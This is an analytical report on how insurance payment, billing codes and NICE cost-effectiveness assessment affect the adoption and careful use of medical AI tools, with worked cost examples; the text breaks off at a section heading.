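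It is unclear how much of this applies to American insurers' patients, because American clinics normally use one reader. AI cannot save them a second reading, and the trial did not compare AI with a single radiologist working alone. Evidence on the older software had the same gap. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it.

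In the United States, the newer software for reading mammograms has no billing code of its own, and some clinics charge women directly. RadNet, a chain of more than 350 imaging centres, launched its AI reading at $60 and later cut the price to $40. Radiology Business' *Rayus Radiology joins others in offering $40 mammography AI add-on service* reports that Rayus also charges $40 and SimonMed $50. A RadNet executive told KFF Health News that 35% of the chain's mammogram patients were paying for the AI reading (*Mammography AI Can Cost Patients Extra. Is It Worth It?*). RadNet (2025) told investors that the share had passed 45% by the third quarter of 2025.

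RadNet's subsidiary DeepHealth makes the software, and results for another program may not apply to it. DeepHealth has announced its own American study of more than 579,000 women at 109 sites, which it says supports the program's clinical effectiveness. The study is large and covers the right population, but the seller's account of it deserves more caution than a randomised trial would.

Patients were still paying directly for AI in 2026. In June, Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) described the cash charges as a surprise to women who expected free screening. In October, the radiologist Amy Patel warned in Diagnostic Imaging's *Could AI Deepen the Disparities with Breast Imaging Access?* (2026) that lack of reimbursement could worsen inequities in breast care.

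Medicare paid for CAD on little evidence, and the software reached most Medicare patients. A large randomised trial supports the newer tools, yet fewer than half of women at RadNet receive them. The comparison is rough because RadNet's customers are not a national sample, but it suggests that payers have not consistently steered clinics towards the better-tested software.

### What insurance claims record

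In *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023 for CPT codes created since 2015 that clinics use only for AI products. The claims came mostly from commercial health plans and covered more than 210 million people. The search found 32 codes for 16 procedures.

Those codes appeared on about 91,500 claims, or roughly one in 175,000. About 90% of those claims were for either estimating blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan or automated screening for diabetic eye disease.

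| Procedure | Codes took effect | Claims to June 2023 | Example of a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary blood flow | 2018 | 67,306 | $930.34 (Medicare, doctor's office) |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2021 | 15,097 | $45.36 (Medicare) |
| Coronary plaque | 2021 | 4,459 | $371.55 (Anthem, median) |
| Liver MRI | 2021 | 2,428 | $692.91 (Anthem, median) |
| The other 12 combined | 2022 or 2023 | 2,220 | – |

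The Anthem prices are rates that the private insurer negotiated in California and New York. A high price evidently did not guarantee heavy use. Eye screening was priced at a fraction of the liver analysis, yet clinics billed for it about six times as often, though far more people need an eye check than a liver MRI.

Part of the concentration arises because some codes are older than others. The median procedure had been billable for only about a year, and the coronary blood flow codes predated all the others by more than two years. Wu and colleagues also could not see AI used without a dedicated code, which includes the newer mammogram software and everything that hospitals fund from the fixed price of a stay. Their figures therefore show how use varied among tools with a code, but not whether those tools spread faster than tools without one.

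Medicare's figures are newer and higher. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt, found that claims for AI services rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, while the number of patients rose from 2,582 to 104,769. AI analysis of coronary blood flow again had the most patients, nearly 100,000 over the whole period.

Some of the Medicare growth, however, probably came from a research project rather than from fees for routine care. Almost 40,000 patients had an AI analysis of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, under a code that took effect only in 2023. They made up more than a third of that year's patients, and Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains them.

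### Authorised devices and paid codes

FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, and CMS's software list has 36 billing codes, about one for every 40 devices. This ratio does not show what share of devices earn money, because competing products can share a code, some products need several, and the list covers only services that CMS chose to call Software as a Medical Service.

The gap is widest in radiology. About 80% of the AI algorithms that FDA has cleared are for radiology, but at the start of 2026 the field had only the two permanent codes for coronary software. In 2025 the American Medical Association added codes for AI analysis of chest images, heart ultrasound and prostate biopsy, but all were temporary.

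### Could good tools simply attract both?

Payment and use may go together because both depend on a tool's quality. The coding system also links them, since wide use under a temporary code helps a service earn a permanent one. Coronary plaque analysis took that route, and a permanent code replaced its four temporary ones in 2026, according to AHRA. Radiology Business reports that most imaging AI has no permanent code mainly because too few clinical studies show a benefit to patients.

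Congress approved payment for CAD before anyone had tested the software widely in ordinary practice, and later studies found no real benefit, so the software's quality can't easily explain both the payment and the use.

Radiologists may have adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) because they believed in its quality. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, concluded that radiologists had embraced CAD in an effort to find more cancers. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, reported that some radiologists doubted money would much influence the decision. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a review, lists higher detection rates, time saved and, in some settings, profit among the reasons for uptake. In *Mammo plus CAD increases cancer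 detection at cost of more false positives*, Fenton, whose work is the main source for the role of Medicare, told Fierce Healthcare that both Medicare's support and the hope of catching invasive cancer early had contributed to CAD's use.

The switch to digital mammography probably helped CAD become nearly universal, because CAD is easier to run on a digital image than on film, but it does little to explain CAD's sudden start. At the consortium's facilities, the share of screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. In 2003, however, radiologists were already using CAD on 26.9% of Medicare's screening mammograms. Although the two populations differ, most of that early use must have been on film.

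The timing favours payment as a cause. CAD had been on sale for three years with little uptake, then its use rose more than fivefold within two years as Medicare's payment took hold. The payment probably caused much of that first jump, but it is far less certain how much of the later spread it caused.

### Changes in the fee and differences between payers

If the fee drove use, use should have changed when the fee did. The increase to $19.13 in 2003 was only about 8%, too small to explain much by itself. Medicare later cut the fee by more than half, to roughly $7 by 2015, but the share of facilities with CAD stayed at about 90%.

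Payment could still be a cause, even though this seems to count against it. A facility that already owned the software could run it on one more mammogram for almost nothing, so even $7 was worth having. A fee may matter most when a clinic is deciding whether to buy the software. After that, habit and a small profit are enough to keep it running.

A better test would be whether clinics stopped using CAD after the separate fee ended in 2017. But since the codes were merged, a mammogram claim no longer shows whether the clinic used CAD.

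CAD use also varied somewhat by where women had their mammograms. Rao and colleagues found that in 2008 radiologists used CAD on 81% of Medicare screening mammograms in private offices and 70% in hospitals, a gap they did not consider large. Owners of private offices may respond more directly to a fee, but their offices may also differ from hospitals in patients or equipment.

Comparisons between payers give limited evidence of whether payment affects AI use. About half of Medicare's patients belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private plans receive a fixed sum for each member. Manatt found fairly similar rates of AI use in these plans and in traditional fee-for-service Medicare. This is weak evidence that the type of payment does not matter, because a plan that receives a fixed sum can still pay its doctors for each service, in which case the doctors' incentives are much the same in both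 programmes.

RadNet (2025) offers a small piece of evidence on the other side. In late 2025, the company told investors that several of its larger capitated medical groups had agreed to cover AI mammogram reading, which most patients still had to buy themselves. Such a group would bear the cost of treating a cancer that screening missed. RadNet did not report whether use changed among those groups' patients.

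Use also varied widely within Medicare. In 2023, 136 of every million Medicare patients in Vermont received an AI service, compared with nearly 13,000 per million in Minnesota, where Mayo Clinic is based. Regional contractors set the price for most of these codes, so payment differed across the country, but price differences are unlikely to explain a nearly hundredfold gap. Manatt suggests incomes, rural populations and the presence of academic hospitals as other causes.

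### Eye screening after code 92229

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, a program that diagnoses this damage from photographs of the back of the eye. No doctor has to read the photographs, so a primary care clinic can offer the test. If the program detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.

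The program had FDA authorisation but no billing code of its own until CPT code 92229 took effect in January 2021. CMS set a national price of $45.36. It assigned no work units, because no doctor does the reading, and 1.34 practice expense units, compared with 0.53 for the equivalent service without AI.

Wu and colleagues found that claims grew rapidly after a dedicated code became available in 2021, reaching 15,097 by June 2023. This is weak evidence that the code increased use, because claims under it would have started from zero even if clinics had already been using the program.

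The total is also small. The claims database covered more than 210 million people, several million of whom must have had diabetes. Even with a permanent code and a national price, the program had reached only a tiny fraction of the patients who might use it.

Part of the reason may be that a clinic has to cover the camera, staff time and the vendor's charge out of about $45. According to an analysis cited by Wu and colleagues, clinics may lose money on every patient they screen. Wu and colleagues also cite practical obstacles, such as poor lighting, slow internet connections and the need to get patients' consent. A billing code alone doesn't give a clinic enough reason to buy a tool that loses money or disrupts its work.

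### Tools that spread without a code

Hospitals can adopt clinical AI, even a weak tool, without a billing code or other encouragement from Medicare. Hospitals across the United States adopted a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although they could not bill for its predictions. Their electronic records vendor supplied it, so adding it took little extra effort. Wu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation that found the program less effective than doctors had thought.

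AI note-taking software has no billing code of its own. Practices affiliated with Massachusetts General Hospital were using AI on mammograms at no charge to patients when KFF Health News interviewed Constance Lehman, a breast imaging specialist there. Lehman said charging would not support equity, because only women who could afford the fee would get the extra analysis.

These cases show that hospitals use some AI tools they cannot bill for, but not that money is unimportant. Bettelheim reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that weak payment for clinical AI has led health systems to favour administrative tools, which bring more reliable financial benefits. A hospital can still use AI it cannot bill for if the software saves staff time, brings in more revenue or costs very little to switch on.

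An American clinic gains little financially from using AI to read mammograms unless it charges women directly for it. The clinic pays for the software and still needs a radiologist to read the scans. An earlier diagnosis benefits the woman, and perhaps the insurer that would otherwise pay to treat a more advanced cancer.

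## Does the way AI is paid for change how carefully it is used?

Once a clinic has bought an AI tool, using it carefully costs extra. Someone has to test the tool on the clinic's own patients before relying on it, check its output for each patient, and monitor its errors afterwards. How the clinic is paid affects whether it recovers those costs. Most writing on this question is based on reasoning about incentives, and little of it measures what clinics do. *Valuing diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a pricing scheme for diagnostic software and calls itself one of the first empirical assessments of an AI payment model, but its main result concerns what payers would spend.

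An invented example shows how the incentives differ. A program that reads scans costs a hospital or medical group $10 per run. Each finding it misses adds $20,000 to the cost of the patient's later treatment. Proper local testing and monitoring cost $50,000 a year.

| Form of payment | Effect of one more run | Who pays for the missed finding | Who pays for testing and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
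| Per use, at $35 a run | The hospital gains $25 | Mostly the payer, since the hospital bills for the extra treatment | The hospital, which needs the margin on 2,000 runs |
| Bundled payment for a stay | The hospital loses $10 unless the run saves it money | The hospital during the stay, mostly the payer afterwards | The hospital, out of the fixed price |
| Capitation | The medical group loses $10 unless the run prevents later costs | The group, for as long as the patient stays with it | The group, which recovers the cost by preventing three such misses a year |

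In every case the patient suffers the harm itself, and a hospital or group that was negligent may also have to pay damages.

### Payment for each use

Under fee-for-service, the hospital earns its $25 whether or not the patient needed the run. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that this is a bigger problem for AI than for older devices because software is cheap to run again and can produce a result without a clinician requesting one.

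Overuse is likely when the fee for each run of an AI tool exceeds the combined value of the patient's benefit and the clinician's saved time. For a low-risk patient, these might be worth $8 and $4, so a $35 fee would reward a run worth $12. The incentive to overuse the tool tends to grow, because computing gets cheaper while the fee stays the same until the payer revises it.

The incentive also depends on who insures the patient. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that private insurers pay about 2.8 times as much as Medicare for automated diabetic eye screening. A clinic therefore has more reason to screen a privately insured patient than a Medicare patient with the same medical need. Jain and colleagues add that vendors who charge per use have a reason to promote the tool, while their customers may limit use arbitrarily to control costs.

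Errors cost the hospital little under this form of payment. A false alarm usually leads to another scan or a biopsy, which the hospital can bill for, as happened with computer-aided detection on mammograms. A missed finding costs the hospital money mainly if the patient sues or other doctors stop referring patients. The hospital could spend its margin on testing the software, but its payment doesn't depend on doing so.

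The evidence for overuse comes from older technology. Parikh and Helmchen cite research in which lower fees were associated with fewer unnecessary scans for stroke and other conditions. They concede that it may take years to find out whether Medicare's per-use payments have caused overuse of AI. Even then, the answer would cover how often hospitals run the software, but not how closely anyone checks the results.

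### Bundled payment

A hospital paid a fixed price makes no extra profit from running the AI unnecessarily, but it must also recover the cost of every check through savings. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* (2026) counts shorter stays, fewer complications and fewer readmissions among those savings.

A hospital has a financial reason to catch errors that lengthen a patient's stay. It has less reason to look for errors whose harm appears after discharge, when another clinic or a nursing home has to deal with it. Medicare's penalty for high readmission rates partly corrects this, but only for harms that bring the patient back to hospital.

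Parikh and Helmchen see advantages in having no separate payment for AI. Hospitals and doctors may judge a tool's value better than a payer can, and they may respond faster when a better one appears. But some benefits, such as a shorter wait for the patient, never show up in a hospital's accounts. Parikh and Helmchen also cite telemedicine as a case where low payment in the early years can discourage a useful technology.

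*Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* (2022), a reply to their article, also objects that hospitals that have to fund AI themselves may favour tools that find more patients for profitable services of little medical value. It adds that when hospitals fund AI, the payer gives up a way to influence how it is used after approval.

### Capitation

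Capitation gives a medical group the strongest financial reason to care about errors whose harm appears later, because the group also pays for the later treatment. That reason weakens if patients change insurers every few years, since the group may pay for careful monitoring while a competitor gets the savings.

The fixed sum Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans is also higher for members whose records show more serious illness. Jain and colleagues mention allegations that FDA-cleared screening tools were used to add diagnoses to patients' records even when no further care followed. In such a scheme, using the tool more brings in more money, much as it does under fee-for-service, and a false positive raises the payment as much as a true positive.

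Capitation can also reward refusing care. Jain and colleagues warn that tools for deciding which older patients receive care after a hospital stay may override clinicians' judgement to save Medicare Advantage plans money. They cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that could be adjusted to produce more denials and came with a promise to save $3 for every $1 spent. A wrongful denial saves the plan money at first, so the plan has little financial reason to look for such errors.

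It is unclear whether capitated groups adopt much technology. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, cites a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts. Under these contracts, groups of doctors and hospitals share responsibility for the cost and quality of their patients' care. Only a third of the organisations had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, and they used it alongside ordinary treatment. The survey measured adoption, so it cannot show whether the adopters were more careful.

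Some broader evidence links this kind of payment to better care. CMS says patients in accountable care organisations are less likely to have uncontrolled diabetes or high blood pressure. But the practices that join may have been better organised to begin with, and the comparison is not about AI.

PHTI raises a practical problem that applies to all three forms. Most hospitals and clinics have contracts with several payers on different terms, and it is impractical to redesign care for only some of their patients. A radiologist, for example, is unlikely to check the software more closely because a scan is from a capitated patient. The payment form that covers most of a clinic's patients probably determines the routine for all of them, which makes it hard to measure how payment affects care by comparing patients within one hospital.

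### How a billing code fixes the doctor's role

The wording of billing codes also affects how carefully AI is used. The American Medical Association (AMA) classes the software its codes cover as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, according to what the software produces and how that output is used in care. It introduced the classes in 2022, and its code panel revised them in May 2026. The table follows the definitions in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*. Another qualified health professional can also fill the doctor's role.

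| Class | What the software produces | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, without a derived score or a conclusion | Interprets the data and writes a report |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, without a conclusion | Uses the measure in other work, such as a patient visit or planning an operation |
| Autonomous, level I | A definitive diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
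| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that will take effect unless someone stops it | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand |
| Autonomous, level III | Treatment or other action that the software starts by itself | Oversees performance, usually over many actions, and can intervene |

The three classes also require different evidence. An augmentative measure should match one already in clinical use or, if it is new, be supported by evidence that it affects how doctors manage patients. Autonomous software must report the measures behind its conclusion.

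"Assistive" and "autonomous" can mean different things to different organizations. PHTI's example of an assistive tool is software that recommends a change of medication for a clinician to approve. Under the AMA's definitions, that looks more like level I autonomy, because the software recommends a specific treatment and the doctor accepts or rejects it. A policy requiring closer monitoring of "autonomous" AI would therefore cover different products depending on whose definition it used.

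The class guides how the panel words a code, and the wording determines what a clinic must do before it can claim the fee. If a code requires a physician's interpretation and report, a clinic that lets the software work alone cannot properly bill for that code. This formally keeps a person involved even where safety law would allow less human involvement. AMA expects some human role to continue even with autonomous devices. In AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Dr. Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the classes, says that these devices will remain subject to the doctor's judgement.

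A signed report does not show how carefully the doctor checked the scan. Suppose a billing code pays $30 for interpreting a scan that software has already marked, however long the doctor spends checking it. A doctor who spends three minutes on each scan completes 20 an hour and earns $600, while one who spends one minute on each completes 60 and earns $1,800.

Each three-minute check takes two extra minutes, in which the doctor could have earned another $60. If the longer check catches one more serious error in every 200 scans, the practice loses $12,000 in fees for each additional error caught and is not paid for catching it.

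Real doctors have reasons to resist this incentive. Many are salaried and receive no fee per scan, there may be no extra scans waiting to be read, and a doctor who signs a report can be sued over a missed cancer. Professional pride surely matters too. The calculation shows the direction of the incentive, and I expect it to be strongest in a busy practice whose owners read the scans themselves.

CMS does not check how long each reading takes. It bases payment for a doctor's work partly on surveys of the time a service takes, and its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) calls those surveys unreliable, with low response rates. The same document reports that Medicare's price for many operations includes follow-up visits, although several years of CMS data show that the visits are not taking place. Some of those patients may not have needed a visit, but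 a fee can evidently include a doctor's time for years without the patient receiving it.

Medicare pays for some services, such as psychotherapy, by time. A timed code for checking AI output would stop penalising clinicians who spend three minutes on a check, but it would pay them the same whether or not they checked carefully.

### AI note-taking software

AI note-taking software, often called an ambient scribe, listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor should correct and sign. Here too, the doctor may sign after only a quick glance. Clinics cannot bill for a scribe. According to Jain and colleagues, they justify the cost with lower burnout and staff turnover, better documentation for billing, or the expectation that doctors will see more patients in the time saved.

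Documentation matters because American doctors bill office visits at several levels and earn more for more complex visits. If, hypothetically, an AI licence cost $300 a month and the next billing level paid $40 more, a doctor would cover the fee by billing eight visits a month one level higher. That may be entirely proper if the doctor used to leave real work out of the notes, but it is improper if the extra detail makes a simple visit look complex.

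Payment rules give clinics uneven reasons to correct mistakes in AI-written visit notes. If the software records an examination that never happened, the error may support a higher bill. If it leaves out a drug the patient mentioned, the bill probably stays the same, but the next prescription could be dangerous. Careful proofreading protects the patient in both cases, but it adds nothing to the clinic's income and uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

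Insurers can respond by auditing notes or by paying for a lower level than the doctor claimed. Either would discourage inflated bills, but neither would check for the omitted drug. Jain and colleagues describe upcoding, or billing for more serious illness than the patient has, as a problem often reported with tools that Medicare Advantage plans use. For scribes, they give no estimate of the effect on billing, no account of insurers' countermeasures and no error rate. Their article therefore supports the idea that the incentive exists but does not show how large it is.

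### Who may supervise remote monitoring

In a November 2026 rule, a payer decides who may monitor patients. In remote monitoring, a device at home sends readings such as blood pressure to a care team. Many practices hire an outside company to supply the devices and the nurses who follow the data. *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices* (Zionts, 2026) describes a woman in rural Georgia who sees her doctor every quarter and talks to a remote nurse every month. She credits the programme with helping her lose weight and lower her blood pressure.

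From 1 January 2029, Medicare will pay for remote monitoring only when clinical staff employed by the practice carry it out, according to the pharmacists' association NCPA (2026). CMS had proposed to start two years earlier, but *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency postponed the change after an outcry from the virtual care industry.

The proposal followed reports in 2024 and 2025 by the health department's inspector general, who raised concerns about fraud, missing data and patients who received no treatment from the clinician who prescribed the device. Holland & Hart's *Proposed CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Rule Tightens RPM Requirements* quotes CMS's view that outsourcing can "fragment care" and leave the billing practitioner too little involved. CMS also doubted that outside companies were providing everything the codes require.

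The companies can legally keep offering the service after 2029, but Medicare will not pay a practice that uses their staff. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Center on Healthcare, a nonprofit, told Zionts before the delay that the rule would virtually eliminate or sharply reduce remote monitoring for many Medicare patients, with rural areas among the hardest hit. NCPA had argued that the rule would endanger some pharmacists' ability to provide the service.

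CMS has a reasonable case that a doctor who bills for supervision should supervise. But employment is a crude measure of good oversight. An employed nurse with too many patients may miss a dangerous reading that a well-run outside team would have caught, and the employment requirement does not measure how quickly anyone responds. Holland & Hart also note that the proposal did not define "direct employee".

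The rule could increase or reduce the use of AI. Cadence, a company that PHTI describes, combines monitoring devices and AI with a remote prescribing team that works within primary care practices. In June 2026 it announced $100 million in funding to automate more of this care. A practice that loses its outside nurses might hire its own, give up monitoring, or buy software that lets one employed nurse follow many more patients. Buying the software would satisfy the employment requirement but reduce the human attention each patient gets. Nobody can observe which option practices choose until the rule takes effect.

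### Which form of payment is safest?

Parikh and Helmchen propose several forms of payment without choosing one. They want payers to reward outcomes instead of volume, for example by paying more for stroke software if studies after its launch continue to show faster treatment. They also suggest temporary add-on payments, prizes for tools that solve a problem the payer has specified, and higher payment for software that works across different hospitals and patient groups. The last idea comes closest to paying for safety testing, but they describe it as a reward for results from before the product goes on sale, so it would not pay a hospital to test the software on its own patients.

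Jain and colleagues are less confident in the form of payment as a safeguard. They see risks in charging by use and in charging by performance. Under the latter, a vendor that earns a share of savings or extra revenue may profit from denials or upcoding. Their main remedy is to evaluate tools before and after deployment, including through local tests, because a tool's value depends on the workflow around it. They propose starting with a national network of testing laboratories and later providing shared software so that hospitals could run the tests themselves. This would make testing cheaper, but hospitals would still need a reason to do it.

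PHTI considers performance-based payment and capitation better suited to AI than fee-for-service, but thinks neither gives hospitals enough reason to adopt it. Hospitals pay for licences, retraining and oversight upfront, while the returns come late and go partly to others. PHTI favours new models that tie payment to results, as Medicare's ACCESS programme does by withholding half the payment until patients improve. It wants prices to start high and fall as use grows and evidence accumulates.

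Falling prices would limit waste, but they could also leave less money for human checks, which do not get cheaper the way computing does. PHTI partly anticipates this by asking payers to compensate clinicians for oversight and quality assurance. It also accepts that payment by results needs a measurable outcome that can be attributed to the tool. Blood pressure qualifies, but primary care patients may have several conditions, treatments and doctors at once, which can make attribution difficult.

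None of these recommendations is based on a measurement of how carefully clinicians use AI under each form of payment. Parikh and Helmchen reason from older devices, and Jain and colleagues reason from published cases and vendors' business models. PHTI reports on a workshop in May 2026 whose participants included technology developers and investors, who have a stake in how payers treat AI. All three give more attention to overuse and cost than to unnoticed errors.

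Based on incentives alone, capitation looks safest for a tool that detects disease early in patients who stay with the same group for years. It looks much less safe for a tool used to decide who receives care, because the payer has more to gain from a wrongful refusal under capitation than under a bundle or a separate fee. Researchers could test this directly by following similar clinics that use the same software under different forms of payment, and recording how long clinicians spend on each result and how many of the software's errors they catch.

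## What evidence do payers demand before they cover a tool?

Before covering an AI tool, a payer can ask for evidence that it works and is worth its price. England has one of the most explicit systems. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses drugs and other technologies for the National Health Service (NHS) and publishes its methods in detail. American payers also ask whether a tool works, but each sets its own standard of proof.

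### How a health technology assessment works

A hypothetical company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays so that emergency doctors miss fewer of them. NICE begins its assessment by writing a scope that specifies the software's use, the patients and the intended benefit. A recommendation to use the software for checking X-rays that a doctor has already read does not extend to using it to decide which X-rays a doctor reads first.

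The scope also names a comparator, normally the care NHS patients already receive. For the fracture software, this might be an emergency doctor who reads the X-ray at night and a radiologist who checks it the next morning. The software would look much better against the emergency doctor alone, because the radiologist would catch many of the same fractures a few hours later.

Next, an external group reviews the evidence. It searches for published studies and also considers the company's unpublished data if they are detailed enough to judge by the same standards. NICE doesn't normally accept a study of one company's product as evidence for another's, unless it is assessing the products as a class. This is stricter than the FDA's 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to an earlier device. Evidence on an older version of the same product can count, but the group has to comment on how far it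 still applies.

The group then builds a model of costs and benefits. Few studies follow patients from a diagnostic test to their recovery, so NICE accepts models that link several studies. One study might show how many more fractures doctors find with the software, another how treatment changes, and another how much patients gain from earlier treatment. The group must justify each link. If doctors ignore the software's marks, for example, its accuracy doesn't help patients. Models can include strong assumptions, but the group must state them and, where possible, test how much the result depends on them.

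Finally, a committee considers the model alongside the views of clinicians, patients and companies. It can recommend routine use, use while the company collects more evidence, use only with research or other non-core funding, or no use. It can also limit a recommendation to staff with certain training or to a particular care setting.

### The price of a year in good health

Assessors need a common unit of benefit to compare fracture software with a cancer drug. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life, as NICE explains. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. A gain of 0.05 QALYs equals about 18 days in full health.

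The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of each QALY gained:

Cost per QALY = (cost with the tool − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with the tool − QALYs with current care)

Suppose the fracture software costs £15 a scan and prevents one missed fracture in every 500 scans. Each extra fracture it catches gives the patient 0.05 QALYs and saves the NHS £400 in later treatment. The 500 scans cost £7,500, or £7,100 after the saving, so the NHS pays £142,000 per QALY. If the vendor cuts the price to £2 a scan, the net cost falls to £600, or £12,000 per QALY.

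As of 2026, NICE uses two cost-effectiveness thresholds in England. For most health technology other than medicines, it generally considers anything below £20,000 per QALY cost-effective, and it wants a stronger case as the figure rises towards £30,000 and beyond. For products that go through a technology appraisal, the process it uses for medicines, NICE now applies a range of £25,000 to £35,000. It has proposed using the higher range across all its guidance, but the government has confirmed it only for appraisals.

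| Price per scan | Net cost of 500 scans | Cost per QALY | Against £20,000–£30,000 | Against £25,000–£35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15 | £7,100 | £142,000 | Far above | Far above |
| £4 | £1,600 | £32,000 | Just above | Within the range |
| £2 | £600 | £12,000 | Below | Below |

The software's accuracy and the evidence on its safety are the same in every row, so only the price changed the verdict. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a product NICE recommended makes fewer errors than one it turned down, because the recommended product may simply have been cheaper.

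Errors affect the result only through their costs and their effects on health. If one scan in 100 led to an unnecessary CT scan costing £100, the extra £500 would raise the ratio at the £2 price from £12,000 to £22,000. The assessors could also subtract QALYs for the radiation.

The software also doesn't have to perform as well if its price is low. At £2 a scan, it stays within £20,000 per QALY if it prevents at least one missed fracture in every 700 scans. At £15, it would have to prevent one in every 93. NICE calls this kind of break-even figure a "switching value".

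The same thresholds apply to a tool that costs less than current care but is worse for patients, though few people would call them a safety test. Suppose a hospital replaces a second human reading with software and saves £50,000 a year, but patients lose one QALY in total because more findings are missed. The saving per QALY lost exceeds £30,000, so the committee could accept the tool. The argument for accepting it is that the NHS could buy more health elsewhere with the money, but the patients whose disease the software missed would not be the ones who benefited.

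Some AI tools now go through the more generous process. Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* (2026) reports that a small number of technologies will go through appraisal and that the NHS will pay for those that pass, as it does for medicines. AI tools that examine tissue samples for prostate and breast cancer are among the first candidates. Ministers have also referred AI for reading chest X-rays, subject to further evidence.

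### NICE's standards for digital and AI tools

Most software never gets a full assessment, so NHS organisations often have to judge it themselves. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) gives them 21 standards, and a 2022 update added requirements for AI. The standards depend on which of three risk tiers the software is in.

| Tier | Purpose of the software | Example | Must the company provide separate evidence of effectiveness? |
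|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable health effect likely for individual patients | A system that manages non-clinical staffing | No |
| B | Helps people communicate about their health, keep a diary or live healthily | A symptom diary | No |
| C | Informs or guides care, or diagnoses or treats a condition | Analysis of brain scans after a stroke | Yes |

The evidence NICE requires for tier C depends on what the software does. For a diagnostic tool, NICE asks for at least one high-quality study of the product itself, which can measure its accuracy against an accepted reference. Accuracy alone doesn't establish that patients benefit, so the company may need to link the accuracy results to studies of what happens after diagnosis. Software that treats a condition needs a study that compares outcomes, preferably a randomised trial. NICE accepts less uncertainty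 where a mistake could cause death or lasting disability.

In all three tiers, the company should show that the product worked in a British pilot. For AI, NICE suggests a test in "silent mode", in which the software analyses a hospital's data but nobody uses the results in care. The hospital can then check whether the software performs as expected on its own patients and equipment, which is local testing that no form of payment reliably rewards.

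The company and the buyer should also agree on a plan for monitoring the software after deployment. For AI, NICE wants this to cover:

- how often the company expects to retrain or update the software, and with what data
- how it will measure performance over time, including any decline in particular groups of patients
- who will receive reports of changes, and when

The buyer should evaluate the software again if its purpose changes. The company must also define how much professional oversight the software needs, from checking every result to periodically reviewing trends.

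A shorter list of 16 standards applies to products that enter a programme to gather evidence. It leaves out the effectiveness study and the British pilot but keeps the monitoring plan. That seems the right priority, because a hospital has more reason to watch software closely when its benefit is uncertain.

These standards would address many of the problems in earlier sections, but NHS buyers don't have to use them. NICE expected to review the framework every year, but its latest update is from August 2022, before hospitals began using large language models widely. An AI note-taker sold to save doctors' time could plausibly fall into tier A, which requires no effectiveness study, even though a drug missing from the notes can hurt a patient.

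NICE's full assessments can handle updates differently. NICE says that when a company is likely to release new versions often, the guidance may specify the performance a product must maintain to remain cost-effective. For the £2 fracture software, this could be one prevented miss in every 700 scans. The idea is good because it gives hospitals a definite figure to check, but it is optional, and a hospital could apply it only if somebody was counting the fractures that doctors missed.

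### Medicare and private insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from deciding coverage by a cost-per-QALY threshold, as NICE does. Medicare's test is whether a service is reasonable and necessary. That test has no formal limit on price, so the fracture software should get the same coverage decision at $2 as at $15.

For a national decision, CMS reviews the evidence, publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a ruling that binds every contractor. Where there is no national decision, a regional contractor can make a local one through a similar process, and the contractor in the next state may decide differently. Under its policy on genetic tests for Medicare members, for example, Providence Health Plan considers the national ruling first for certain tests that FDA has approved or cleared. For other tests, it turns to local policies and, in some regions, to a registry of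 tests that a contractor has reviewed.

Private insurers often deny coverage for new tests, devices and software by calling them "investigational" or "experimental". ACLA's *Investigational and Experimental Laboratory Testing*, a health plan policy on the Louisiana health department's website, applies the label to genetic tests with too little data to determine their net effect on health. According to the policy, such tests often reach clinics long before the required evidence exists.

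*Evaluating the Utility of Genetic Panels*, another insurer's policy, notes that contracts exclude investigational services and that providers may bill patients for them. It encourages providers to warn patients first. Patients may therefore pay for the tests whose benefit is least certain.

"Investigational" is also less informative than NICE's advice. A NICE committee can distinguish a tool that needs more research from one that nobody should use, while an insurer can give the same label to software that no one has studied and software that failed in several studies. The insurer also saves money by refusing coverage, at least in the short term, so a doctor can reasonably ask what evidence would persuade it to cover the tool.

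### From approval to national use: coronary blood flow

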